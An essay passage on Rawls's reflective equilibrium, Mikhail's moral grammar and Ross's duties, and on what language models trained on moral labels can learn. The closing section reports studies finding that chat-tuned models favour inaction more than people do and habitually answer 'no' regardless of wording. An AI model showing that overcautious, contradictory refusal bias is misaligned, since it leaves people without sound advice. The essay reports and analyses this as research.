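Autopsies can show whether a hospital's doctors were right, but ethics has no comparable check, so the presumption depends almost entirely on the standards for choosing judges. Alican (2017) argues in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics* that Rawls's results were, from the beginning, more doctrinaire than a method promising objectivity should have allowed. The choice of judges is one place where doctrine could enter. Rawls wanted judges with open minds and wide sympathies, but someone who thinks moral insight comes from obeying scripture would choose different judges and find a presumption in favour of different principles.

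The presumption does not automatically extend to Mikhail's grammar either. His participants were disinterested and had time to think, but nobody checked whether they were open-minded or weighed each person's interests as carefully as their own. On Rawls's 1951 argument, the fact that rules describe these participants' verdicts is not yet a reason to adopt the rules.

### Goodman on induction

In 1971 Rawls referred his readers to a few pages of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), in which the philosopher Nelson Goodman discusses induction, or reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. For example, people who have always seen the sun rise expect it to rise tomorrow. David Hume had argued in the eighteenth century that nobody can prove such an inference sound. Logic does not guarantee it, since the sun could fail to rise without contradiction. Experience does not guarantee it either,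 since arguing that induction will work in future because it has worked in the past already relies on induction.

Goodman thought philosophers were demanding a guarantee they could not have, and did not have even for the rules of deductive logic. They change a rule if it would allow an inference they are unwilling to accept, and they reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. Once the rules and the accepted inferences agree, each is as justified as it can be. So when Hume described how people ordinarily reason from experience, he was already addressing the question of which inferences are valid, and Goodman thought philosophers owed Hume "belated apologies".

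If ethics works in the same way, moral theorists can accept every premise of the argument and lose nothing. Their theory would describe people's moral reasoning and thereby help determine which moral reasoning is good.

In 1980 the philosopher Stephen Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett pointed out that people's inferences can agree with a rule they accept even when the reasoning is bad. Many people believe that black becomes more likely after a long run of red at roulette, and a logic textbook of the 1870s taught a rule to that effect. Recording what happens after ten reds in a row on a fair wheel shows the mistake, since red and black then come up equally often. Mikhail describes Goodman's subject as ordinary, *reliable* inductive practice, and records of this kind help to show which practices have been reliable. The people of the valley have a rule that permits slavery and verdicts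 that agree with it, but they have no comparable record to check them against, so Goodman's argument does not answer Hare.

### Principles that rational people would choose

Mikhail himself cautions that Rawls did not rely on Goodman alone. Rawls also requires that moral principles be ones that rational people would choose, a requirement with no counterpart in induction or grammar.

They make the choice in the *original position*, an imagined meeting at which people settle the basic rules of their society behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about how people and societies work, but not their own talents, social position or idea of a good life. Each wants as much as possible of the things that are useful for any aim, such as liberty and income, and is indifferent to how the others fare. Rawls argues that they would choose two principles. One guarantees everyone the same basic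 liberties. The other allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst off and are attached to positions that everyone has a fair chance to hold. Rawls considers the outcome just because the procedure is fair, in the same way that the result of a fair bet is fair whoever wins.

This lets Rawls criticize the valley in a way that a grammarian could not. Someone who does not know whether she will be an owner or a slave has a strong reason to reject slavery, whatever the people there now think. Nobody behind the veil would have a comparable reason to prefer the English "in Tokyo" to the Japanese "Tokyo ni". Rawls's full theory is therefore meant to do more than supply principles that yield people's judgments, and to that extent the argument does not apply to it.

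How much the requirement justifies depends on what counts as a rational choice. Suppose the valley has 100 people. With slavery, 10 of them have a level of well-being of 1 and 90 have a level of 12. Without slavery, all 100 have a level of 10. Rawls thinks that people in the original position should use the *maximin* rule, which compares the worst outcomes. Since 10 is better than 1, they reject slavery. The economist John Harsanyi thought that they should assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose the higher average:

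With slavery: (10 × 1 + 90 × 12) / 100 = 10.9

Without slavery: (100 × 10) / 100 = 10

On these invented figures, Harsanyi's rule permits slavery. Rawls defends maximin by arguing, for example, that people behind the veil have no basis for estimating probabilities. But he also says that he wants to define the original position so as to get the desired solution. If maximin is attractive partly because it leads to verdicts people already accept, it cannot give those verdicts wholly independent support.

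Mikhail's principle of double effect might fail a test of this kind. Suppose six people know that one of them will be the heavy man on Frank's footbridge and the other five will be on the track, but not who will be where. Each has a 5 in 6 chance of dying if the rule forbids pushing, and a 1 in 6 chance if it permits pushing. Anyone who wanted to live would choose to permit it, unless they used maximin, which gives no answer because the worst outcome under either rule is death. Rawls could reject the example because he designed the original position for society's basic institutions, not for single acts. But Mikhail would still need another way to show that people have reason to want a rule they judge by.

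### Two accounts of reflective equilibrium

Rawls changes the original position to fit people's judgments, and also changes the judgments to fit the principles. Reflective equilibrium is the point where he can stop, at least for the moment. Mikhail insists that it is a state of affairs and not a method, and observes that *A Theory of Justice* gives two different explanations of it.

In section 4 Rawls looks for the best description of the choice of principles. He begins with conditions that most people find reasonable and works out which principles follow from them. If the principles allowed religious intolerance or racial discrimination, he would probably have to change the conditions, because people are surer that both are unjust than they are about what makes an agreement fair. In other cases he might give up a judgment instead. He reaches equilibrium when reasonable conditions yield principles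 that match the remaining judgments.

In Section 9, where he makes the comparison with grammar, Rawls looks for the best description of a person's sense of justice. Someone who reads an appealing account of her sense of justice may change a few judgments to fit it, especially if she can explain why she got them wrong. Rawls says that the best account for moral philosophy is the one that matches her judgments after she has made these changes.

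| | Section 4 | Section 9 |
|---|---|---|
| The theorist compares | ways of describing the initial choice | descriptions of a person's sense of justice |
| Equilibrium supports the claim that | the principles are justified | the principles describe the person |

Rawls introduces the later account with the words "As we have seen", as though he were repeating himself. His critics thought he had confused describing a sense of justice with justifying one. Mikhail replies that the same principles could describe people's sense of justice, help explain how they acquired it, and also be justified. He takes this combination to be Rawls's philosophical ideal, in which common-sense morality turns out to have a rational foundation.

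That ideal is consistent, but two properties can be compatible without one being evidence for the other. A tax code can be both the law and fair, but a lawyer who accurately reports what the code requires has given no evidence that it is fair.

### A theory that may change its subject

Rawls distinguishes a narrow and a wide form of reflective equilibrium. In the narrow form, a person considers only those accounts of her sense of justice that already fit her judgments, apart from small discrepancies. In the wide form, she considers every conception of justice that she could plausibly adopt, along with the philosophical arguments for each. Narrow equilibrium leaves her sense of justice much as it was, while wide equilibrium may change it radically. Rawls says that moral philosophy is concerned with the wide form.

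Suppose a theorist shows Maria a principle against using people as means. She sees that it conflicts with her verdict on the two-page version of Ned's story, and she withdraws the verdict because she had lost track of the plot while reading. This is a step towards narrow equilibrium. Linguists would accept it, because speakers also withdraw a judgment when someone points out that they misread the sentence.

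Now suppose that Maria spends a year reading utilitarians and studying the experiments on personal force. She decides that her objection to Frank was only a dislike of shoving, and that he ought to push the man. She has adopted different principles rather than corrected a mistake in applying her old ones, so the theorist describing her moral competence has to start again.

Linguists do not use their theories to change the judgments of the people they study. If a linguist showed a speaker an elegant grammar and so persuaded her to accept "Frank is more foolish than Joe's", other linguists would say he had spoiled his data. Rawls recognized this difficulty, and he did not expect a linguistic theory to change people's sense of grammar very much, though he thought it conceivable. He contrasted both moral theory and linguistics with physics, since astronomers who dislike an accurate account of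 how the planets move cannot make the planets move differently.

A psychologist could still claim wide equilibrium as part of psychology, because what people would believe after hearing all the arguments is a question about people. Rawls wrote of it in these terms in 1975, when he asked which conceptions people would affirm once they had considered the alternatives and the grounds for them. But he also required the equilibrium to satisfy "certain conditions of rationality". People may be persuaded by a bad argument because it is eloquent. The inquiry remains psychology if the theorist counts every change of mind, but counting only those made for good reasons requires moral philosophy to decide which reasons are good.

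### Daniels's reading

The philosopher Norman Daniels gave the most influential account of wide equilibrium, in papers of 1979 and 1980. He defines narrow equilibrium as consisting of a person's considered judgments and a set of principles that organises them. Wide equilibrium adds the background theories behind the best arguments for the principles, which may concern what persons are like, what part morality plays in a society, or how institutions work. Daniels wanted these theories to have some support beyond the judgments that the principles were meant to fit, because otherwise the theories would only repeat those judgments.

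In the 1980 paper *On some methods of ethics and linguistics*, Daniels rejects the claim that moral theory aims at principles that yield people's judgments. The main task in the study of syntax may be to find the grammar that accounts for a speaker's competence, but characterising a person's moral competence is not the main task of moral philosophy, because philosophers must also choose between competing moral conceptions. English grammarians face no similar choice, since a grammar that fits another language better does not compete with theirs.

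Rawls had described both narrow and wide equilibrium as states that a theorist reaches while investigating human psychology. Daniels keeps the terms but redefines wide equilibrium so that it is no longer about psychology, and then concludes that the central part of the analogy no longer holds. Mikhail calls this a "terminological sleight of hand". He also points to a footnote in which Daniels limits the criticism to the psychological view of linguistics. Daniels leaves open a comparison with Katz's view that sentences are abstract objects.

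Mikhail is right about what Rawls wrote, but that mainly settles who may use the term. Daniels could give the triple another name and still ask which moral conception a person should accept. Mikhail himself lists that question separately from the descriptive one.

Daniels is too quick to say that descriptive adequacy is not of central interest to moral philosophy. If people condemn Frank mainly because he uses his muscles, that finding belongs in the triple as a background theory, alongside theories of the person and of society. It would give Maria a reason to re-examine one of her judgments. Psychologists can supply such evidence without turning moral philosophy into psychology, much as doctors can tell a court how someone died without deciding who is guilty.

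### The observer and the believer

Rawls's answer in 1975 was to distinguish the role of studying moral conceptions from that of holding one. A moral theorist, as an observer, describes the structure of the moral conceptions that people hold. Because these are hard to make out, Rawls advises starting with the ones that philosophers have worked out in detail. Theorists may also study themselves, since they are readily available, but they must then keep the study apart from their own use of a moral conception, which they may regard as a correct account of right and wrong.

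The argument that moral theory is psychology is sound for Rawls's observer but does not apply to the believer. In practice the two roles are harder to separate, at least for someone studying herself. To find out whether she would still hold her conception in wide equilibrium, she has to find out whether the arguments against it would convince her. That means thinking about the arguments and deciding whether they are any good, since she can hardly find out by watching herself from outside.

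In a 2003 essay on Rawls's ideas about justification, T. M. Scanlon similarly distinguished two readings of reflective equilibrium. On the *descriptive* reading, the aim is to characterise the conception of justice that some person or group holds, while on the *deliberative* reading, it is to work out what to believe about justice. Both readings restrict the data to considered judgments, the first because these best show what the person thinks and the second because they are the most likely to be right. Scanlon regarded the deliberative reading as more fundamental.

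On the deliberative reading, a theory that yields judgments need not describe the people who make them. Suppose a visitor to the valley weighs a slave trader's reasons for thinking the auctions fair. Her conclusion is about the auctions, not about herself or the trader.

Scanlon also warned that the deliberative version, if made as wide as possible, may amount to the truism that people should decide what to think about justice by weighing the arguments for every view. A linguist's method has more content because it specifies which judgments to collect and requires the rules to reproduce them. Reflective equilibrium loses some of that content when everything is open to revision. Its remaining content is the claim that judgments about particular cases count as evidence, which Singer denies.

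### Testing Ross's list of duties

W. D. Ross, a leading twentieth-century intuitionist, accepted that claim. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he called the convictions of thoughtful people the data of ethics, just as perceptions are the data of natural science. From them he drew a list of *prima facie duties*, considerations that always count for or against an act, though other duties may outweigh them. A promise to meet a friend for lunch is always a reason to go, but the duty to save a child drowning on the way outweighs it.

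Schwind (2017), in *Ethical intuitionism and the linguistic analogy*, points out that psychological findings could undermine Ross's theory, because Ross argued against his utilitarian rivals partly by appealing to "what we really think". If people really think something else, that argument fails. Schwind therefore treats Ross's claims about common sense as hypotheses and compares them with Mikhail's results.

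| Ross's duties | Nearest counterpart in Mikhail's grammar |
|---|---|
| Not harming others | Prohibition of intentional battery and homicide |
| Justice | One person's life is worth as much as another's |
| Helping others | Rescue principle |
| Keeping promises, making amends, gratitude, self-improvement | None |
| None | Principle of double effect |
| None | A ranking of harms, with death worst, then injury, then damage to property |
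| None | Self-preservation principle: people do not consent to contact that would kill them |

The lists match only in part, but Schwind thinks the gaps do little to weaken Ross's view. Nobody in a trolley story has made a promise or owes anyone a favour, so the experiments could not have revealed those duties. Ross concentrated on cases that utilitarians find awkward, such as promises, and had no occasion to discuss double effect. This explanation is fair, but it also means that four of Ross's seven duties have not been tested.

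A second disagreement is about whether people can know their own principles. Ross thought that a mature person who reflects on several cases can see the principle behind them, whereas Mikhail stresses how badly people explain their verdicts. Schwind replies that careful reflection sometimes succeeds. Thomas Aquinas arrived at the doctrine of double effect in the thirteenth century by thinking about self-defence, and people arguing about abortion or assisted suicide often make progress by working out which principles they rely on in easier cases. Speakers seldom need to work out the principles of their grammar in this way.

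The two theories differ most over conflicts. Mikhail's rules determine a verdict, while Ross leaves people to weigh one duty against another. The philosopher Aaron Zimmerman raised the case of killing one person as a means to saving a very large number, which many people would permit but the principle of double effect forbids. Mikhail answered that a theorist can add an "unless" clause to the rule. Schwind objects that the seriousness of a duty varies so much with the circumstances that the clauses would never end. If so, the rules could not meet all three of Mikhail's requirements: that they settle each verdict on their own, cover all moral judgments, and be simple enough for a human brain to store. Schwind would give up the first requirement. The rules would identify the considerations that matter, and people would use their judgment to weigh them.

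That last move is less secure than it looks. The formula that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used weighs harmful intent against lives saved with two fixed numbers and no list of exceptions, so a finite mind could store something like it. Schwind can reply that real weights shift from case to case, but only experiments could show how much. Leaving the weights to judgment is also a problem for anyone who wants a descriptively adequate theory, because the theory then gives no verdicts where duties conflict. Schwind thinks common sense favours weighing so clearly that the claim hardly needs empirical support, which is in tension with the paper's own advice to treat claims about common sense as hypotheses.

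Schwind concludes that Mikhail's findings partly vindicate Ross. They do so only because Ross assumed that thoughtful people's convictions are a source of moral knowledge. He thought these convictions reveal a moral order that is as much a part of the universe as the truths of geometry, and Schwind acknowledges that many philosophers find this the least plausible part of the theory. Without some such assumption, even a perfect match between Ross's list and people's judgments would show only that Ross had described those judgments well.

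## What a trained model would have to learn

Like Ross, developers who train a language model to make moral judgments start from what people think. Their data are usually *labels*, which record a person's verdict on a case or choice between two possible answers to a question. Training adjusts the model until it predicts the labels. Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that developers work this way because people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at stating rules for it.

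A linguist would discount judgments that do not reflect a speaker's competence, but ordinary training rewards a model for matching a person's label regardless of what caused the person to choose it.

### Four possible targets

When Maria read the two-page version of Ned's story, she lost track of a fact and said it was permissible for him to throw the switch. A developer who uses her answer as a label might want the model to learn any of four things.

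| Target | Maria's verdict on Ned, or the truth about him | Data the developer would need |
|---|---|---|
| The verdicts people report | "Permissible" | Her answers |
| The competence behind them | "Impermissible", by her principle about means | Her answers to many cases that differ in one feature at a time, and evidence of what distorts them |
| The verdicts people would reach in reflective equilibrium | Perhaps "permissible", after a year of reading utilitarians | Records of people revising their views, and a standard for telling good reasons from bad |
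| What is right | Open | Cases to which someone knows the right answer on other grounds |

The label directly supplies only the reported verdict. It may agree with what Maria would say in reflective equilibrium, but only by accident.

A model with exactly Maria's competence would get this label wrong. To predict as many labels as possible, a model should also learn that readers lose track of long stories, and that people judge turning a trolley more harshly when they have just read about a push. A theorist of competence wants to remove such effects, but a model predicts answers better by using them. A model that predicted every reported verdict correctly would therefore have learned more than the competence.

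In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) ask whether developers should correct labels for effects like these. They point out that a correction assumes the effect hides "true" values, that it might discard real information, and that someone could abuse it to remove inconvenient answers. As with performance errors, a developer should have independent evidence of what distorted a label before discounting it.

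Verdicts in reflective equilibrium are harder to collect. A developer could record people's verdicts before and after a long discussion, but would then have to judge which changes of mind were based on good reasons.

The gap between reported verdicts and what is right led to a dispute over Delphi, a model trained on a large collection of everyday moral judgments. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), which presented Delphi, distinguishes "people think abandoning babies is bad" from "abandoning babies is bad", and places Delphi's training on the descriptive side. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) replies that a model that gives moral verdicts inevitably creates and reinforces norms. Both points are sound. The labels are evidence of what people think, but someone who asks whether she may leave her baby and reads "it's bad" has received moral advice.

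### How a model can score 98% with the wrong principle

Suppose a developer has labels for 1,000 stories in which someone kills one person and saves several. In some stories the killer uses the victim as a means, and in some the killer uses bodily force. The two features usually occur together.

| | Bodily force | No bodily force |
|---|---|---|
| **Victim is a means** | 490 stories | 10 stories |
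| **Death is a side effect** | 10 stories | 490 stories |

The labels follow the means rule, so the 500 killings in the top row are labeled impermissible and the 500 in the bottom row permissible. A model that has learned "no bodily force" instead classifies the killings in the left-hand column as impermissible. Its answers match the labels in 980 of the 1,000 stories, so it scores 98% with the wrong principle.

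More testing on stories of the same kind will not reliably reveal the mistake. A random test of 100 stories will contain two that can reveal it on average, but about 13% of such tests (0.98¹⁰⁰) will contain none, and the model will get everything right on those.

The tester has to write stories that have one feature without the other. Ned's loop and the trapdoor that Joe opens with a switch both use the victim as a means without bodily force, so they are labeled impermissible but the model classifies them as permissible. In the opposite kind of story, Joe pushes a man off the footbridge to get past him to a switch. This involves bodily force but doesn't use the man as a means, so it is labeled permissible but the model classifies it as impermissible. The model scores zero on a test made up only of these two kinds of story, and 50% on a test with equal numbers of stories from all four combinations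 of the features.

Anyone who had both rules in mind would use the original data to choose the right one, since all 20 stories that distinguish the rules count against the force rule. But a model could learn the force rule and memorise those 20 stories as exceptions. It would then score perfectly on the stories it trained on but be just as wrong about new ones.

Research on grammar shows that what a network learns depends on its training objective, not just its data. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, describe a 2018 experiment in which networks trained to turn statements into questions learned to move the first "is" or similar verb, a mistake that Chomsky says children never make. In 2025, other researchers used the same data with a different training objective, and their networks learned the correct rule.

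A tester also has to think of the rival rule before writing a story that exposes it. As a precaution, the philosopher Joshua May and researchers from Google DeepMind and elsewhere recommend in a *Nature* paper that testers vary many features, including some that should make no difference. According to the UAB Reporter (2026), they note that lying may be acceptable to protect a surprise party, but is no more acceptable on a Monday than on a Tuesday.

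One paper defines moral competence as producing morally appropriate answers on the basis of morally relevant considerations. This definition is stricter than Mikhail's, under which a slave trader may be fully competent. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the paper's starting point to Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance, and adds that there is disagreement over whether the word "competence" suits language models at all.

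### Looking inside the model

A model that agreed with Maria about every possible story might still reach its verdicts differently, just as two calculators can square a number by different procedures. Researchers have to examine what happens inside the model to compare how it and Maria reach their verdicts.

Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, propose a way to measure a language model's competence at a task. They call a model competent to the extent that its answers depend on the properties that determine the correct answer and not on properties that merely tend to accompany it. For example, the verb in "orangutans are primates" is "are" because the subject is plural, so adding "a genus of apes" after "orangutans" should not change the verb. To measure competence, they train a second program, a *probe*, to detect a property from the model's internal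 activity. They then alter that activity until the probe detects a different value, and check whether the model's answer changes.

A moral version could use the story of Frank. The researchers would alter the model's internal activity so that it represented the collision as a side effect, without changing how it represented the shove. The verdict should change to "permissible" if the model used the means rule and stay the same if it used the force rule.

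When earlier researchers removed a property from the first stages of a model's processing, later stages could often recover it, so an unchanged answer did not prove that the model didn't use the property. Davies and colleagues designed their technique partly to address this problem, but researchers using it still have to decide which properties to look for, which requires already having a theory of the competence.

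### Labels from many people

The labels so far have followed a single rule, but real labels come from many people. Halpern and colleagues observe that standard training treats these people as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. If people have different I-moralities, the pooled labels may not describe any one person's I-morality.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla consider two premises about Ned. They agree that he acts wrongly if both are true and not otherwise.

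| | Ned uses the man as a means | It is wrong to use someone as a means, even to save five | Ned acts wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Carla | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Ana thinks saving five lives justifies what Ned does. Ben thinks Ned only diverts a trolley, and Carla agrees with neither of them. Each person's views are consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A model that learned the majority's answer to each question would give a combination of answers that all three regard as incoherent.

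The pattern comes from legal theory. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, illustrate it with three judges who must decide whether a contract was valid, whether the defendant broke it, and whether the defendant is therefore liable. In another example, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the guard would work and that the loss of pay is bearable, yet all three workers vote against buying it, because each rejects a different premise.

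List and Pettit also prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgments if it accepts every combination of consistent individual views, gives everyone equal weight, and settles each question in the same way, using only people's answers to that question.

Even if a developer collects only final verdicts and ignores the premises behind them, pooling can still produce a rule that nobody holds. For example, a third of the people who supply labels might condemn using a victim as a means, a third might condemn bodily force, and a third might approve of whatever saves the most lives.

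| Case | Means rule | Force rule | Save the most | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank shoves the man | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible | Wrong |
| Ned throws the switch | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Joe pushes a man aside to reach a switch | Permissible | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |
| Denise turns the trolley | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |

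The majority verdicts fit the rule that an act is wrong only if it involves both bodily force and using someone as a means. The rule is coherent, but none of these people judges by it.

Training on percentages instead of majority verdicts would preserve more information. The model would learn that two-thirds condemn Frank, a third condemn Ned, a third condemn Joe and nobody condemns Denise. But the figures would be the same in a different population, where a third condemn either feature on its own, a third condemn only the two together, and a third want to save the most lives. To distinguish the two populations, a developer has to know which answers came from the same person. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects instead reduce the labels to a majority vote and discard the rest as noise.

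Choosing how to combine people's labels means deciding whose views prevail, and nothing in any individual's moral competence corresponds to that choice. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 people rank three options and three well-known voting rules produce three different winners. Under idealised conditions, the most common way of training on choices between pairs of answers also amounts to a voting rule. It ranks each answer by how often people would prefer it to a randomly chosen rival, which tends to favour answers that few people strongly dislike.

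### Language models as theories of grammar

Linguists and philosophers disagree about whether a language model can be a theory of linguistic competence. The model is trained on what people have written, which depends on their memory, mood and purposes as well as their I-language.

In *Modelling Language*, Grindrod (2024) describes two of the strongest claims made for language models. Marco Baroni regards an untrained network as a general theory that defines a range of possible grammars. He regards the same network, once trained on a particular language, as a grammar of that language, because it can predict which sentences an idealised speaker would accept. Steven Piantadosi argues that language models are successful enough to justify rejecting Chomsky's approach altogether.

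In *Large language models are not about natural language*, Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) call the models useless for linguistics. In their view, models find statistical patterns in strings of words, whereas the human mind builds hierarchical structures that determine what a sentence means. Futrell and Mahowald reply that a system trained on strings can represent more than strings, just as children learn from a stream of sound but come to know more than patterns of sound. Researchers have also found hierarchical structure in models by altering their internal activity. But Futrell and Mahowald do not think models replace linguistic theory, which they still regard as the best account of human competence.

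Dupre makes a more specific objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models*. A text reflects its author's grammar, but also the author's beliefs, intentions and need to be understood. Training finds a compact way to capture the whole mixture, which may not contain the grammar as a separate part. For instance, people often say "Had lunch at Franky's earlier", which some linguists consider a learned exception to English grammar and not a product of it. Linguists also choose between grammars by looking at other languages and at how children develop, and the training text contains no such test.

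Moral labels also mix people's principles with their reading errors, the effects of story order and what they are willing to admit. Dupre's argument gives a reason to doubt that a model will separate the principles from these other influences without help. It does not rule this out, and altering a model's internal activity in experiments is one way to test whether the model has done so.

Grindrod avoids the objection by treating a language model as a scientific model of an *E-language*, the public language of a community, rather than of anything in a speaker's head. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) goes further and holds, with the linguist Witold Mańczak, that a language is the totality of its texts. Models trained on moral labels might likewise describe what Mikhail calls an E-morality. For pooled labels, that is more plausible than a claim about any individual's mind. But the way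 the votes were counted produced the majority's apparent rule about force and means, which was not part of any shared morality.

### What learning from text shows about inborn structure

If a model with no inborn knowledge of grammar can learn grammar from text, perhaps children can too. Dupre calls this a possibility proof. It shows that the data can be enough for some learner, but not that children learn in the same way. The proof is weaker if the model had advantages that children lack, such as much more data. Children hear between two and seven million words a year on one estimate, while recent large models train on tens of trillions of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words.

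In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) trained small models on amounts of text closer to a child's experience, after deleting every sentence that directly demonstrated the rules they would test. They then gave the models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and recorded which the models treated as more probable. With only 10 million words of training text, models of the type now in general use preferred the grammatical sentence more often than the 50% expected by chance on all four kinds of rule. Scores ranged from 78% on when "want to" can become "wanna" to 53% on words like "herself", with 56% on forming questions.

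These results count against the claim that grammar is impossible to learn without inborn rules, but 53% is far from mastery. On questions, models trained on 50 million words did no better than those trained on 10 million, although children mostly follow the right rule by about the age of five. Yang and colleagues also built in three biases that might help, such as a preference for nearby words that faded during training. The biases improved the models' grammar overall but did not consistently help with the rules being tested.

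Another argument concerns *impossible languages*, which have rules unlike those of any human language, such as a rule that depends on counting words. Bolhuis and colleagues argue that language models learn these as easily as real languages, so studying the models can show nothing about how children learn. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, found instead that the small model GPT-2 learned English more efficiently than impossible variants of it. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, then tested more languages and variants and found that in most cases GPT-2 learned the impossible variants as easily as the real languages.

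People may not fail this test. Futrell and Mahowald cite an experiment in which adults learned an impossible version of Italian about as well as the real language. Bolhuis and colleagues cite the same experiment for its brain scans, which showed a different response to the impossible rules.

Dupre points out that those who think models are informative need two results that are in tension. The models must favour human languages, because otherwise they are too unlike children, but they must have no inborn bias towards language, because otherwise they are no evidence that children lack one. Both could be true if the preference came from a general way of finding patterns. *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (2026) accordingly looks for a general-purpose learner that comes to prefer human-like patterns without a bias specific to language. Futrell and Mahowald think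 the models' success does not refute inborn biases, but suggests that these could be soft preferences rather than a small set of switches.

A moral version of Yang's experiment would delete everything about trolleys and double effect from the training text, then train a model on about as much of the rest as a child encounters. If the model still distinguished harm as a means from harm as a side effect, that would weaken the claim that children need inborn help to do so. The same result from a model trained on most of the internet would not weaken it, because philosophers have explained double effect there many times. Researchers can't run a moral counterpart of the research on impossible languages until nativists say which moral systems no child could acquire.

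Such experiments matter for a complete theory even if the trained model's verdicts are perfect. *A conclusive remark on linguistic theorizing and language modeling* (2025) argues that a linguistic theory that does not seriously address how people acquire a language is at best descriptively adequate. A model of moral judgment would have the same limitation if its training had nothing in common with a child's upbringing.

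### From what people judge to what is right

Suppose that developers solve all these problems. They collect enough answers from each person, separate principles from distortions, and confirm by looking inside the model that it reaches verdicts as people do. The model would then know what people judge, in the sense that it could derive any person's considered judgment about any case. Whether it would also know what is right depends on a further premise:

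1. The model's verdicts are those that people's moral competence yields.
2. The verdicts that people's moral competence yields are right.
3. So the model's verdicts are right.

Training and testing can support only the first premise. The second is about people and was disputed long before anyone built a language model. The second premise is false in the valley where everyone approves of slavery, and a perfectly trained model there would approve of slavery too.

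A weaker version of the second premise may be easier to defend, for example that people's competence is usually reliable about harm between strangers. The model's verdicts would then be just as reliable, but only about such cases. Further training on people's judgments could make the model copy their competence more exactly, but it could not make that competence more reliable.

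## What tests of language models have found

In 2021 Liwei Jiang and colleagues trained a system called Delphi to judge new cases, using about 1.7 million of people's judgments of everyday situations. They merged existing collections of these judgments into one, the Commonsense Norm Bank. Their paper, *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, cited the procedure Rawls had proposed in 1951.

People who checked Delphi's answers agreed with about 92% of them. But visitors to a public demo soon found that a few extra words could reverse an answer. Delphi condemned genocide but could approve of it if the question added that genocide would make everybody happy. Few people's principles would produce both answers, but a model might well give them if it had only learned that people tend to approve of making others happy.

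Delphi also lacked much of what Rawls had asked for. The people who labelled its data did not have to meet his conditions for competent judges, and its training produced no principles that anyone could inspect. Its score shows that a model could match the verdicts people report on cases like those in its training data. The score is not evidence that Delphi had an underlying system of principles, and the reversals suggest that it did not.

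*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares people's judgments on real dilemmas with those of general-purpose language models. The models matched people well when most people agreed, but they missed much of the range of opinion when people were divided, and they relied on a narrower set of values than people did. They tended to approximate the majority view, which need not reflect any one person's principles.

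### The lever and the footbridge

Most people accept Denise's act and reject Frank's, and language models can reproduce this contrast. *A moral Turing test* reports it for two versions of GPT-3.5, davinci-002 and davinci-003, which are long out of date. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) compares models on a lever case and a footbridge case. It calls the contrast the clearest evidence that models reproduce the structure of familiar human judgments. Because models have no bodily aversion to pushing anyone, the paper suggests that they have learned how people describe the moral importance of personal force, and that safety training may have reinforced this.

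If models learn the contrast from text, they may just have learned the usual answers to a famous puzzle. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) is partly designed to check for this. It repeats an earlier study whose prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem" and then asked whether to pull the lever. It runs the original prompt 1,000 times for each model and case, and also tries seven trolley prompts and four footbridge prompts. One of these describes the tracks and the people without naming the problem, to test whether the name affects the answer. Another asks for "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No".

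Even if a model judged the lever and footbridge cases differently under every wording, this would not show which principle was responsible, since a rule about using people as a means and a rule about bodily force both produce that difference. The results therefore support the claim that models' verdicts match those people report, but do not show what system produces the models' verdicts.

The reasons that models give don't settle the matter either. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) analyses models' explanations in more than 600 trolley scenarios. The advanced models appealed more to duties in balanced scenarios and more to consequences in imbalanced ones. A single principle could produce this pattern, even though it looks like switching between two moral theories. Mikhail's principle of double effect allows a harmful side effect only if the good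 outweighs the bad. It permits turning the trolley away from five people towards one, but not away from one person towards another. Someone who followed the principle might therefore mention the ban on killing in the balanced case and the numbers in the imbalanced one.

### Acting and not acting

People tend to judge causing harm by acting as worse than letting it happen. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder tested whether language models share this tendency. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. The researchers first compared the models' answers to 22 dilemmas with those of a representative sample of 285 Americans. In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did, and a second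 study with 490 people found the same thing.

In the second study, all the models except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, a bias that people did not have. 404 Media gives the example of someone who is on an important call when a roommate has a serious problem. A model that answers "no" both when asked whether to leave the call to help and when asked whether to stay on the call rather than help has given contradictory advice.

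So these models show an exaggerated form of the human preference for inaction, mixed with a habit that has no moral content. Both biases may come from the way developers turn models into chatbots. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that they appeared in the version of Llama 3.1 tuned for chat but not in the version trained only to predict text. They were also absent from Centaur, a model that researchers had tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments.

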